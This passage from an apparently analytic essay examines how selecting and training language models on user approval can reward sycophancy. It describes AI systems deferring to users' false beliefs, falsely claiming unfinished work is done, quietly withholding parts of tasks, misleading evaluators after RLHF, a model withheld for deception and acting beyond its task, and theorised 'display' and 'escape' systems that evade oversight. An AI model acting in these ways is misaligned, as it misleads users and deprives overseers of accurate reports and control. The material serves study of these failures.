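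The rollback restored GG, a version from late March that was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates, which included GG, had made the chatbot too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI returned to GG anyway because it did not want to lose GG's gains in math, science and coding. OpenAI therefore kept a sycophantic model in service because of its competence, not because of user approval. Any selection rule that does not account for deference can let a deferential model through, including a rule based entirely on correct answers.

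#### The revised review

Before the incident, the safety evaluations that could block a launch mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination (false statements presented as fact) and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. After the rollback, it committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process and planned to let volunteers try some releases early. It promised to give spot checks more weight and to announce even subtle updates.

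These changes mostly address selection. For training, OpenAI said it would revise how it uses feedback so that long-term satisfaction carries heavy weight. This should help if users tire of flattery, but long-term satisfaction is still a measure of approval. If the model endorses a user's bad plan, the user may stay satisfied until the plan fails, and may not blame the model even then.

In July 2025, Georgetown Law noted that OpenAI had published only high-level summaries of its fixes, had not arranged independent verification, and had not disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on releases. Outsiders therefore have to judge the new process mainly by later decisions.

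### Grok 4.1

xAI, the developer of the Grok chatbot, published more numbers when it released Grok 4.1 in November 2025. According to the announcement, xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company quietly gave preliminary versions to a growing share of its users from November 1 to 14 and ran blind comparisons on live traffic. Grok 4.1 won 64.78% of its comparisons with the previous production model. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that is a lead of about 106 points on Arena's scale.

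xAI's separate *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports a sycophancy test from Sharma and colleagues. In the test, a user asks a question and tentatively suggests a wrong answer, for example that the fourth element in sodium bicarbonate is nitrogen rather than hydrogen. The score is how often the model goes along with such suggestions. The card also reports a dishonesty rate from MASK, which uses 1,000 questions to compare what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally.

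| Measure | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arena rank at release of Grok 4.1 | 33 | 1 | 2 |
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| Average of nine knowledge and skill tests | 0.61 | 0.61 | not reported |

The last row is our average of the card's biology, chemistry and cybersecurity tests. Six scores rose slightly, one stayed the same and two fell. The larger drop, from 0.47 to 0.37, was on finding and correcting mistakes in laboratory protocols. xAI chose these tests to detect dangerous abilities, so they cover only part of what users need. The announcement also reports significantly fewer hallucinations, but relative to a different model, Grok 4 Fast.

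Approval rose sharply, measured knowledge barely changed, and the rate of factual sycophancy more than doubled, which fits the hypothesis. But this kind of sycophancy can't explain much of the rise in approval. Suppose one message in ten contained a mistaken suggestion. The versions of Grok 4.1 agreed with such suggestions 12 to 16 percentage points more often than Grok 4 did, so the extra agreement would affect at most 1.6% of comparisons. Even if it turned all of those from losses into wins, it would add only 1.6 points to the win rate, and Grok 4.1 finished nearly 15 points above an even split.

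Users must therefore have been responding mostly to something else, and the announcement's examples suggest it may have been empathy. When a user writes that they miss their cat, the older model offers brief condolences, while Grok 4.1 writes several tender paragraphs and ends with a heart. This reply is not sycophantic, since the user has said nothing that needs correcting. The Decoder, a technology news site, suggested that more empathy may bring more sycophancy. If so, sycophancy may have increased along with qualities that users liked for other reasons. The model card can't confirm this, because it doesn't test empathy and sycophancy separately.

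The case is even weaker as evidence about selection. xAI doesn't say whether the comparisons decided the release, how many versions it compared, or whether the "previous production model" was Grok 4. It also used other AI models as judges to optimize Grok 4.1's style and personality during training, so the added sycophancy could come from what those judges rewarded. xAI trained the model specifically to be less sycophantic and says this worked, so its rate of sycophancy would presumably have been even higher without that training.

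### Llama 4 and the public leaderboard

Meta's preparations for Llama 4 are the largest known case of a developer testing candidate models on public voters. Singh and colleagues counted 27 private Meta variants on Arena's main leaderboard, all in March 2025, and Meta had another 16 on the leaderboard for models that handle images. The researchers had no access to the private scores, so we don't know whether Meta released the variant that voters liked best, or whether that variant was unusually agreeable. Arena also didn't guarantee that the version on its leaderboard was the one customers could use.

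Testing so many variants can produce a high score even if none is better than the rest. The uncertainty of about 20 points in the researchers' own Arena scores implies a standard deviation of roughly 10. With that much noise, the highest-scoring of 27 identical copies would land about 21 points above its true level by luck. Real variants differ, so the best one gains more. The size of the additional gain is unclear because *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports its simulation results inconsistently, giving about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from twenty in another.

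Singh and colleagues also tested whether a developer can raise approval without raising general knowledge. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on data that was 0%, 30% or 70% from Arena. They had GPT-4o compare each copy's answers to 500 difficult Arena prompts with those of another small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The win rate rose from 23.5% to 42.7% and then to 49.9% as the share of Arena data increased. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, the copies scored 66.5%, 64.4% and 65.9%, in the same order.

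Predicted approval doubled while scores on a knowledge test stayed level or dipped slightly, which shows that the two can move independently. But a few weeks' worth of practice on typical Arena questions might make a model better at answering them, which would be a real but narrow gain in competence. The experiment doesn't show what the voters or their automated stand-in were rewarding. It also didn't measure agreement with users, and it changed the training data instead of choosing among finished models.

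### How closely approval follows competence

Selecting models on approval would do little harm if more competent models nearly always won more votes. Singh and colleagues accept that capability is an important factor in a model's Arena score. Many Arena prompts also concern math, puzzles and code, where a voter has some chance of recognizing a wrong answer.

But a leaderboard can reliably separate strong models from weak ones and still be a poor guide to which of five good checkpoints to release. In the earlier illustration, approval rises by 0.5 per unit of competence and 0.3 per unit of deference. Across models whose competence varies widely, with a standard deviation of 3, approval and competence correlate at 0.87. Among similar checkpoints, with a standard deviation of 0.2, the correlation is only 0.11.

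When voters ranked Grok 4.1 first, Grok 4 was 33rd, although the two models' average scores on the nine tests were almost identical. The jump in rank may not be due entirely to bias, because the tests could have missed improvements in writing or conversation that voters were right to reward.

Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between Arena rankings and ArenaHard, the set of 500 prompts from their training experiment. ArenaHard uses a language model to predict which answers people would prefer, so the correlation shows that one measure of approval predicts another and doesn't involve competence.

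#### Style control

Arena also calculates rankings with style control, which tries to remove the influence of length and formatting. It adds terms for these to the Bradley-Terry formula. In simplified form,

gap in votes = gap in adjusted scores + effect of style differences

Suppose one model wins 60% of its comparisons with another, a gap of 0.41 in log-odds, and its answers are longer by an amount that normally adds 0.25. Subtracting the effect of length leaves a gap of 0.16, so the model would win about 54% of comparisons between answers of equal length.

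This correction can help a terse but accurate model. It can also overcorrect, because some answers are longer for good reason, such as including a step that the shorter answer left out. Its main limitation for studying deference is that it adjusts for length and formatting but not for agreement. It removes none of the credit that a two-line reply gets for endorsing a user's wrong diagnosis. Removing that credit would require two more terms, one for whether each answer agrees with the user and one for whether the user is right.

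### When alignment tests came first

OpenAI's September 2026 decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against the claim that approval determines what companies release. The model was due to appear in ChatGPT and the coding tool Codex in October, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026). Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that it was expected to be a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, particularly on tasks done without human help.

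OpenAI still withheld the model. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because it had shown high levels of deception and would go beyond what it was asked to do without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

As of April 2025, OpenAI had rarely treated deception tests as grounds for stopping a launch. By September 2026, poor results on alignment tests were enough to stop a model expected to be more capable than its predecessor. OpenAI's safety overview of GPT-6 Astra also describes an alignment evaluation earlier in development that can block a model even from internal use.

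The decision shows less about how OpenAI weighs approval, because the reports don't mention any user tests of GPT-6.1 Astra and there may have been no favorable votes to overrule. OpenAI also didn't say that the model was sycophantic. One of the model's faults was that it deferred too little to instructions, so rejecting it favored a model that stays within its task. This differs from rewarding visible deference, provided the tests measured what the model did and not how obedient it sounded.

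OpenAI also made this decision voluntarily. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, credits the company for it but argues that a private company should not be the one to decide. A developer can lift a self-imposed veto when a competitor pulls ahead.

In none of these cases do we know which model the company would have chosen from the same candidates under a different rule. OpenAI has not reported which finalist would have won in April 2025 if sycophancy tests had counted alongside the A/B results. xAI has not said which of its preliminary versions it would have released on accuracy alone, and Meta's variants remain private. We can say that approval influenced the GPT-4o launch and that the released model was sycophantic, but not how much less sycophantic it would have been under another rule. The cases also drew attention for different reasons, one because it went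 badly wrong, so we can't use them to estimate how often approval leads to a bad choice.

### Selection for returning users

A/B tests often track whether users come back, which may reward different behavior than a thumbs-up does. Return visits are easy to count and matter to a company's revenue, while it is hard to tell whether an answer helped. If a company releases only the updates that keep users returning, those updates will accumulate regardless of why users return. Users may return because the model solves their problems, or because it agrees with them, ends each answer with an invitation to continue, or hides its uncertainty so that they don't try a competitor.

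Hill and Valentino-DeVries provide some evidence of this pressure at OpenAI. In early 2023, the company hired an audience measurement firm to track how often people used ChatGPT, which was controversial among its researchers. By April 2025, how often users returned daily or weekly had become an important measure, and HH did well on it. GPT-5, released that August, was less validating, and some users complained that it was colder. In October, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal to increase daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

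OpenAI replies that it aims for "healthy engagement" and that people return because ChatGPT is useful. This objection is serious because a model that gives wrong answers should lose users to a better one. But usage is a doubtful measure of benefit. In a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and MIT, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already struggling may have used it more, but in either case their frequent use was not a sign that they were doing well.

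Another objection is that a single A/B test exerts little pressure, since it is usually used only to decide whether to release an update. Repeated tests can make up for this, though slowly. Suppose that candidate updates have no average effect on deference, that their effects on deference and on measured return visits correlate at only 0.2, and that a company keeps those that raise return visits. Each accepted update then raises deference by an average of 0.16 standard deviations of a single update's effect. At first, random variation between updates hides this increase. After about 40 accepted updates, the accumulated increase is as large as the typical random drift, and after that it is larger. A company that also tests for sycophancy can interrupt this process at any point.

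Deference also may not raise return visits at all. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants said they were more likely to return to an affirming model, but nobody tracked whether they did. HH scored well on both daily return and users' preferences, so its results can't show which measure favored flattery, or whether users came back for its other improvements.

Whether user approval favors deference over competence may depend on the length of the test. Meta compared its character models over seven-day periods, which is long enough to detect that users enjoy being told they are right but probably too short for them to carry out a plan the model endorsed, such as opening a cafe.

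## Sources of deference other than rater approval

User ratings helped make GPT-4o sycophantic in April 2025, but a model can also become deferential without anyone rating its answers. It may learn deference from the text it imitates, or as a side effect of training meant to make it friendlier. A developer who stopped using human approval would still have to deal with deference from these sources.

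One way to look for other sources of deference is to check at which stage of training it appears. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection, which produces a base model. Post-training, which covers everything later, usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example answers, and continues with preference training. Rater approval normally enters at the preference stage, so deference that appears earlier probably has another source.

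### Measuring influence and firmness separately

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, tested 13 checkpoints of open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from five families: OLMo-2, Llama-3.1, Tülu-3, Qwen2.5 and Mistral. They followed each family from base model to release, and for OLMo-2 and Tülu-3 they could also test the stages in between.

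Each checkpoint answered multiple-choice questions from four datasets, with and without an added sentence favoring one option. The simplest version was "I think the answer is B." Other versions attributed the claim to a professor or to a stranger who is nearly always wrong, or stated it more forcefully. The researchers measured the probability the model assigned to each letter.

A suggestion changes an answer only if its influence outweighs how firmly the model held that answer. Yao and colleagues measure both on one scale:

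firmness = ln(probability of the model's own answer / probability of the suggested answer)

push = firmness without the suggestion − the same quantity with it

The model can switch to the suggested answer only if the push is at least as large as the original firmness.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 60% and one wrong answer 20%. Its firmness, the natural log of the ratio of those probabilities, is about 1.1, so a suggestion with a push of 2 toward the wrong answer makes it switch. After post-training, the probabilities are 95% and 1%, and the firmness is about 4.6, so the model keeps the right answer even against a push of 3. Someone who only counted changed answers would conclude that the model had become harder to influence, even though the suggestion's push had grown from 2 to 3.

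Real models became firmer in much this way. Post-training multiplied the typical lead of a model's answer over its second choice by two to twenty, while accuracy changed by only a few points on three of the four datasets. A model that rarely changes its answers can therefore simply be firm, which makes it more likely to keep its wrong answers when challenged, as well as its right ones.

### Claims in the prompt and objections in conversation

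Claims in the prompt already influenced every base model, and the influence depended on the speaker. A professor's statement had more effect than an unreliable stranger's, and an insistent user had more effect than one who hedged. Yao and colleagues made ten such comparisons for each model family and dataset. In 196 of the 200 comparisons, the difference was in the same direction for the released model as for its base.

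Only part of this influence is deference. The sentence "One of the listed options is B" contains no endorsement, yet it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's statement. In base models, the professor's or the user's opinion added only about one unit to that effect. Post-training increased this added effect to between two and four units in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but left it roughly unchanged in the models built on Llama-3.1. It also made the models discount the unreliable stranger slightly, which is an improvement in judgment.

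The results differed when the user objected after the model had answered, saying "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", which gives no reason and names no alternative. Yao and colleagues sorted the questions each model had answered correctly into fifths by firmness. The three base models they could test gave up almost none of their answers in the firmest fifth and at most 20% in any other, except that Qwen2.5 gave up more in its two least firm fifths. Released models gave up more than half of their answers in the least firm fifth and between 6% and 52% in the firmest.

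Naming a wrong answer swayed the models even more. When "I think the answer is B" came before the question, post-trained models followed it on 12 to 52% of the questions they had answered correctly. When the same sentence came as a reply to their answer, they followed it on 61 to 100%. The post-trained OLMo-2 checkpoints gave up every one of their firmest answers. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that was weighing evidence would give up a firm answer less readily than a weakly held one.

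There were exceptions in both directions. Llama-3.1's base model switched to a named alternative about half the time, however firm its answer was. The released Qwen2.5 gave up only about a quarter of its firmest answers, fewer than its base model, so post-training doesn't necessarily produce compliance.

Preference training had no consistent effect on how often models gave way to the bare objection. Tülu-3 models gave way most often after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training made them do so less. OLMo-2 models gave way more often after every training stage.

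### Why earlier studies disagreed

Some researchers have found sycophancy in base models, and others have traced it to post-training. According to Yao and colleagues, the two groups were partly measuring different things. Perez and colleagues (2022) and Wei and colleagues (2023) stated the user's opinion in the prompt and found that large base models already agreed with it. Hong and colleagues (2025) pushed back during a conversation and found that post-training made models more likely to give in. Many studies also counted changed answers, a measure that depends both on how much the user influences the model and on how firmly the model held its first answer.

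This explanation doesn't resolve every conflict. Huang and Cai (2026), in *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 741 checkpoints from 30 lines of development and usually found both behaviors before post-training. They wrote the model's first answer themselves. In one case, a narrator puts peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy. The answer written for the assistant says this was wrong, and the user replies that they are fairly confident it was acceptable. The researchers measured how much more often the model reversed the verdict after this kind of reply than after a neutral remark.

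In OLMo-3 7B, the effect of an opposing opinion rose from 24 to 59 percentage points late in pretraining, within 2,000 steps of the developers adding instruction-style data. In Apertus v1 8B, the effect stayed low until supervised fine-tuning. Across models, the median change between the base and released versions was 11 points, with increases in some models and decreases in others.

Study design may explain much of the difference. Huang and Cai's questions have only two possible verdicts, so even a bare objection implies the other one, and Yao and colleagues found that naming an alternative strongly triggers deference. The base models in Yao and colleagues' study also resisted objections less well on the one dataset with two options per question. A model may also abandon a planted answer more easily because it didn't choose that answer. Yao and colleagues' conclusion is therefore best supported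 for the case they tested, a bare objection to an answer the model itself gave.

Yang and colleagues found that base models gave way even more often, abandoning 59% to 78% of their correct answers. But the researchers' objections escalated from simple disagreement to arguments and citations, and the base models often produced malformed replies.

### Training for warmth

Developers can also create deference while aiming for something else. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o make 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations warmer without changing their content. They then trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. Nobody rated or compared answers during this training.

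The warm models' error rate on factual and medical questions was on average 7.43 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap widened to 11.9 points when the user expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Overall, the warm models were about 40% more likely to affirm false beliefs. Most of the 11 points can't be due to deference, since the warm models also made more errors when the user stated no belief, and the false belief added roughly four points.

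Three of the models were also trained on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than those of the original models, so fine-tuning itself was not the cause. Instructing models to be warm, without training, had a similar but weaker and less consistent effect.

The change mostly did not show up in standard tests of knowledge and mathematics. Only the smallest model scored noticeably lower, on one of the two tests.

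The experiment doesn't rule out approval as an earlier cause, because all five models had already gone through post-training, where they may have learned to associate warmth with agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues consider this possible but also suggest that models may learn the association from human conversation, in which people often soften the truth to be kind.

### Information about the user

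Deference can increase without any change to the model. In their third study, Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models messages from invented users whose claims mostly needed some correction. Placing a one-paragraph profile of the user directly before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. Every model showed an increase, ranging from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini.

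A profile of a different person had little effect, so the models were responding to what they could infer about this user. In Prendergast's theory of yes men, the profile corresponds to a better hint about the boss's opinion. Earlier conversation had a smaller effect. Chats that revealed a personality, even someone else's, raised the rate by 1.70 to 2.55 points, while a long exchange about science and mathematics lowered it by 1.45 points. The profile's effect fell to between 1.82 and 3.87 points when a conversation of 32,000 tokens (word fragments) separated the profile from the message.

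These figures probably overstate the effect on real users, because the invented users have unusually clear opinions and the researchers wrote each message to suit its sender's profile. Still, a developer who compares candidates without giving them user profiles may underestimate how deferential they will be in a product that remembers its users.

### What approval could explain

Rater approval can't explain why models give weight to claims at all, because base models already do. It could explain why some released models give the user's opinion more weight than their base models do. It plausibly contributes to models backing down when challenged, but it isn't necessary for that behavior, which can appear after supervised fine-tuning or earlier.

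Yang and colleagues scored three kinds of sycophancy at each stage. The table shows the average scores across the three model families. On the opinion test, a score of 50% would mean that a model agrees and disagrees with users equally often.

| Test | Base model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandoning correct answers under objection | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
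| Agreeing with the user's opinions | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Validating the user in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Models became more validating in personal advice mainly when they learned to imitate example answers. Their agreement with users' opinions kept rising after preference training. Most of that later increase came from OLMo 3, which gained 11.7 points while learning from tasks with automatically checkable answers. Rewarding correctness on such tasks evidently doesn't stop a model from deferring on matters of opinion.

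Rater approval may still have had an indirect effect, because other language models wrote many of the example answers, and those models had gone through preference training. Yang and colleagues couldn't trace this influence. A test that ruled it out would need example answers from people who weren't trying to please a rater.

Preference training can also change which questions a model defers on without changing how much it defers overall. For six released models, Huang and Cai tried to predict which moral questions each would yield on. After they accounted for how the model answered without pressure, using the checkpoint from its own preference training removed 85 to 98% of the remaining error, while using the base model removed at most 15%. Two models built on the same Llama-3.1 base reacted very differently to the peanut case. The user's opinion raised the probability of a reversed verdict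 from 12% to 94% in one and from 49% to 60% in the other. A developer comparing candidates by average sycophancy could miss such differences.

Wherever a model's deference comes from, choosing on approval can still preserve it.

### AI judges in place of human raters

Replacing human raters with AI judges would remove individual people's taste for flattery, but somebody still has to tell the judge what to reward. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that differences in the judge's grading rubrics produced a 2.95-point gap in inappropriate agreement in a small model. A language model wrote the rubrics, and although its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, some of the rubrics came close to explicitly rewarding it. The rubric for social harmony favored replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

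Each of 20 values had one rubric that stressed it and one that stressed its opposite. The model wrote eight answers to each prompt, an AI judge scored them from 1 to 5, and training favored the higher scores. The copies trained to express the values agreed inappropriately in 39.88% of cases, compared with 36.93% for those trained to express the opposites and 37.89% after training with a neutral rubric. Training to express a value produced more inappropriate agreement than training to express its opposite for all 20 values, and the difference was largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points.

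That effect is modest given how strongly the rubrics were opposed and that the values were picked to reward agreement, although the gap was still widening when training stopped. Stressing some of the randomly drawn values, such as realistic expectations, reduced inappropriate agreement. A developer can therefore rewrite a rubric to favor correction, whereas the tastes of human raters are harder to change.

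A better rubric may not be enough, because the judge is also a language model. If it was trained on human preferences, it may have picked up the raters' bias, as the reward models that Shapira and colleagues tested did on a minority of prompts. The judge also reads the user's message before grading the reply. Models readily give weight to claims in a prompt, so the judge may treat the user's mistaken diagnosis as correct and mark down the answer that corrects it. The judge in this experiment saw only the message, the reply and the rubric, so it had to determine without other information whether the user was right.

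## Whether rewarding visible compliance produces quiet noncompliance

Raters often can't see whether a model did the work it describes, so their approval may favor models that promise everything and leave part of it undone.

The problem arises when a model cannot or will not do what it is asked, as in the earlier example, where it is asked to test every function but can write only half the tests. If it hands over that half and says the rest is missing, it is objecting openly. We call it feigning when the model presents the half as the finished job, whether or not anything in the model intends to deceive.

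### When feigning earns more approval

Let finished work earn an approval of 1 and open objection a smaller amount, u. Feigning also earns 1 if the rater doesn't notice it, but it costs L if the rater does, which happens with probability d. On average it earns

(1 − d) − dL = 1 − d(1 + L)

so feigning beats open objection whenever

d < (1 − u) / (1 + L)

Suppose the penalty for being caught feigning compliance equals the reward for succeeding, so L = 1. If objecting earns a reward of u = 0.2, feigning has the higher expected reward as long as raters notice it less than 40% of the time. If u rises to 0.6, that threshold falls to 20%. The threshold also falls to 20% if u stays at 0.2 and the penalty triples to L = 3.

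Only what raters notice before they rate counts toward d. They will notice a program that crashes on its first run, but they may not notice a missing test until months after they have clicked thumbs-up.

Selection can favor feigning even when the model has no intent to deceive. Suppose two checkpoints do equally good work, but one happens to end every reply with an assurance that the job is finished, whether or not it is. A tenth of the tasks are impossible, raters notice 20% of false assurances, L is 1 and u is 0.2. On the impossible tasks, the assurance gets 0.6 approval on average and an honest report gets 0.2, so the first checkpoint's overall approval is 0.04 higher. A developer who keeps the checkpoint with higher approval also keeps its habit of giving false assurances.

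However, one round of selection would spread the habit only a little. Suppose ten candidates differ in how often they pretend to complete impossible tasks, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, and their average approval has a standard deviation of 0.05 from all causes combined. By the selection formula, the candidate with the highest approval pretends only about 1.2 points more often than the average candidate. If half of the tasks contained something impossible, as long jobs for AI agents might, the increase would be about 6 points. Training on the same ratings could increase the habit much more.

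### Penalties that are too heavy

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, show how making L very large, the easy remedy the formula seems to offer, could backfire. They treat AI systems as a population that reproduces, meaning that people deploy more copies of some systems than of others. When people judge that a system is serving itself instead of them, they cut its copies by a fraction π. They misjudge systems with probability ε.

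The model has four types of system. Each passes its type on to its copies, and the type with the highest growth factor takes over. Relative to a system with no costs or penalties, the growth factors are:

- Self-directed systems ignore what people want, and grow by 1 − (1 − ε)π.
- Compliant systems do what people want at a cost c, and grow by (1 − c)(1 − επ).
- Display systems pay a cost c_D to look compliant without being so, and grow by 1 − c_D.
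- Escape systems pay a cost c_E to spread outside the channels that people control, and grow by 1 − c_E.

In Lo and Zhao's example, compliance costs 0.10, display 0.15 and escape 0.20, and people make errors 10% of the time.

| Penalty π | Self-directed | Compliant | Display | Escape |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | **0.910** | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | **0.873** | 0.850 | 0.800 |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | **0.850** | 0.800 |

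Real compliance does best only when the penalty is between about 0.123 and 0.556. Below that range, systems do better by ignoring people. Above it, occasional wrongful penalties hurt compliant systems so much that systems do better by only appearing to comply.

The upper limit depends on the assumptions that people wrongly penalize some compliant systems and never catch a display. If we halve the error rate to 5%, the upper limit rises above 1, so no penalty is too heavy. If people instead catch a display with probability d, its growth factor becomes (1 − c_D)(1 − dπ). Heavier penalties then help compliance against display whenever d(1 − c_D) is greater than ε(1 − c). In the example, catching about 11% of displays is enough.

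The example's assumption that a display takes more effort than compliance may also be too optimistic. A chatbot can write that a job is finished with almost no effort, while finishing it may be hard. If a display takes less effort than compliance and people never catch it, no penalty makes compliance the better strategy. How often people catch displays therefore matters more than how heavily they punish them.

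Lo and Zhao's result is mathematical and includes no data on real systems. This part of their model leaves out shocks and rewards, and it has no type that objects openly. The result is relevant to how penalties might sort systems that could comply, but not to what happens when a task is impossible.

### How raters treat open objection

Researchers know more about u than about any other quantity in the formula. In *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, Pasch (2025) studied 49,938 single-prompt Chatbot Arena comparisons. Pasch labeled 3,500 replies by hand and used them to train a classifier, which was 88% accurate, to sort the rest. The classifier separated refusals from replies that mentioned a concern or limitation but still attempted the task.

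| Reply | Share of replies | Won | Lost | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal answer | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% |
| Ethical concern, task attempted | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% |
| Limitation mentioned, task attempted | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% |
| Refusal on ethical grounds | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% |
| Refusal because of a limitation | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% |

Voters disliked refusals. Against a normal answer, refusals on ethical grounds won only 4% of the time and refusals because of a limitation won 13%. But voters may have disliked getting no answer more than hearing an objection. A model that voiced an ethical concern and then did the task won slightly more often than one that raised no concern. Replies that mentioned a limitation won somewhat less often, though harder prompts could explain part of that.

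A voter may be right to prefer an answer to a refusal, because the answer may be good. Pasch also found that voters were less harsh on refusals when the prompt was highly sensitive, such as one involving illegal content, and when the refusal was detailed and specific to the prompt. So u depends on the request and on how the model objects.

We can also use the votes to estimate how much refusals might affect a developer's choice of model. If a typical model in this dataset replaced every refusal with a response voters liked as much as a normal answer, its win rate would rise by about 1.4 percentage points. Each refusal carries a large penalty, but refusals are rare on a site where most people ask for things that models can do.

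In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) found that language models acting as judges rated refusals on ethical grounds more favorably than human users did, but found no such difference for refusals based on a limitation. Replacing human voters with AI judges might therefore protect a model from low ratings when it refuses on ethical grounds, but not when it admits it can't do something.

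#### False answers compared with refusals

The threshold depends on how raters compare a refusal with a bad answer. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, tested this with 599 people in the United States. Each person read 18 questions on topics such as health and law, with answers the researchers had prepared in advance. One group saw nine correct and nine false answers. In the other four groups, refusals replaced two or four of the answers, half of them correct and half false.

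People were most satisfied with correct answers, less with false ones and least with refusals, although they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones. We estimate from the published averages that, on a scale from 1 to 5, correct answers scored about 3.8 and false ones about 3.0 in the group without refusals. Unexplained refusals scored about 1.2. Adding a short reason, such as that the system had found conflicting information, raised the score to 1.9 when there were two refusals. When there were four, the score rose only to 1.4, and the change was not significant.

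If raters notice that an answer is wrong and still prefer it to a refusal, feigning will be rated above refusing however often it is detected. The experiment doesn't quite show that raters have this preference, because people recognized false answers only on average, and they may have been much less satisfied with the ones they were sure were false. They also weren't going to use the answers. Someone who had acted on false medical information would probably have rated it lower.

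Participants did not rate the refusing systems' other answers as more accurate. They were right, because half of the answers given were false in every group. The study therefore can't show whether people would come to value refusals from a system that refuses mainly when it would otherwise be wrong.

#### Replies that hide a refusal

*Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to measuring how people react to quiet noncompliance. In the study, 480 people imagined a harmless or harmful motive for a request and then rated the reply. Some replies refused outright, some explained the refusal, and some offered related information instead. Others used what the paper calls partial compliance, in which the reply seems cooperative but is deliberately vague or incomplete and never states that it is a refusal. For example, a reply to a request for classic jokes might discuss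 what makes a joke last without telling one.

People liked full answers best and partial compliance second best. Partial compliance lowered their ratings of helpfulness, satisfaction and other positive qualities by less than half as much as outright refusal did. The imagined motive made little difference. In this study, an open refusal earned less approval than a reply that withheld the same information without saying so.

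Zheng and colleagues recommend partial compliance to withhold harmful details without offending well-meaning users. This is reasonable for dangerous requests, where harmless users at least get some general information. In ordinary work, partial compliance would leave users to discover what is missing, and it conflicts with the Model Spec's rule that a model should be explicit when it can't fulfill an instruction.

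Zheng and colleagues did not find the human preference for partial compliance in the AI systems they tested. Five reward models and a GPT-4o judge often ranked partial compliance last among the ways of refusing, and some ranked outright refusal first when the user had a harmful motive. Nine language models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used partial compliance less often than the more open kinds of refusal. This is evidence that human preferences do not simply carry over into model behavior. However, developers deliberately train models to refuse harmful requests, and may pay less attention to whether a model admits that it ran out of time or could not open a file.

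#### Whether users leave

How much objecting hurts a model's results in an A/B test also depends on what users do after a refusal. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimated this from old chat logs. Language models generate text partly at random, so the same model may refuse one request and answer a nearly identical one. Comparing the users who received each kind of reply is close to an experiment, as long as nothing else about the prompts or users explains the difference.

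Kireyev obtained reasonably precise estimates for 13 combinations of a model and a set of conversations. In seven of them, a refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. For GPT-4.1 mini, the newest of the models, the estimated drop was only 0.2 points. These figures all come from prompts that a moderation system rated at least slightly risky, so they may not apply to impossible but harmless tasks.

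Comparing refused and answered users directly can exaggerate the effect of refusals, because users who send risky prompts tend to stop early whatever the reply. For one older model, this comparison showed a drop of 21 points, which shrank to 3 after Kireyev accounted for the content of the prompts.

Users who send another message don't always approve of the last response. In the logs of one GPT-3.5 Turbo version, 78% of the messages that users wrote after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. A company that counts messages would record these frustrated users as engaged. Conversely, a user who believes a false report that the work is finished may leave at once, satisfied, so counting messages does not always reward feigned compliance.

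### Approval without correctness

The evidence on refusals shows what raters and users prefer, but not whether their preferences change what models do. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) examined whether they do, using small models that are now several generations old. They trained the models to earn approval and asked people to judge work the models produced before and after training.

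Wen and colleagues used two tasks. In one, the model answered a question about a long passage by choosing between two options and arguing for its choice. For this task they used two reward models, one trained on human judgments of similar arguments and the other on Chatbot Arena votes. In the other task, the model wrote a program and was rewarded if it passed two simple tests, which imitated how people had checked programs in a pilot study.

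Thirty-five experienced readers then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Both groups earned more money for correct judgments. Training the models raised the judges' approval in all three cases but barely changed how often the models were right.

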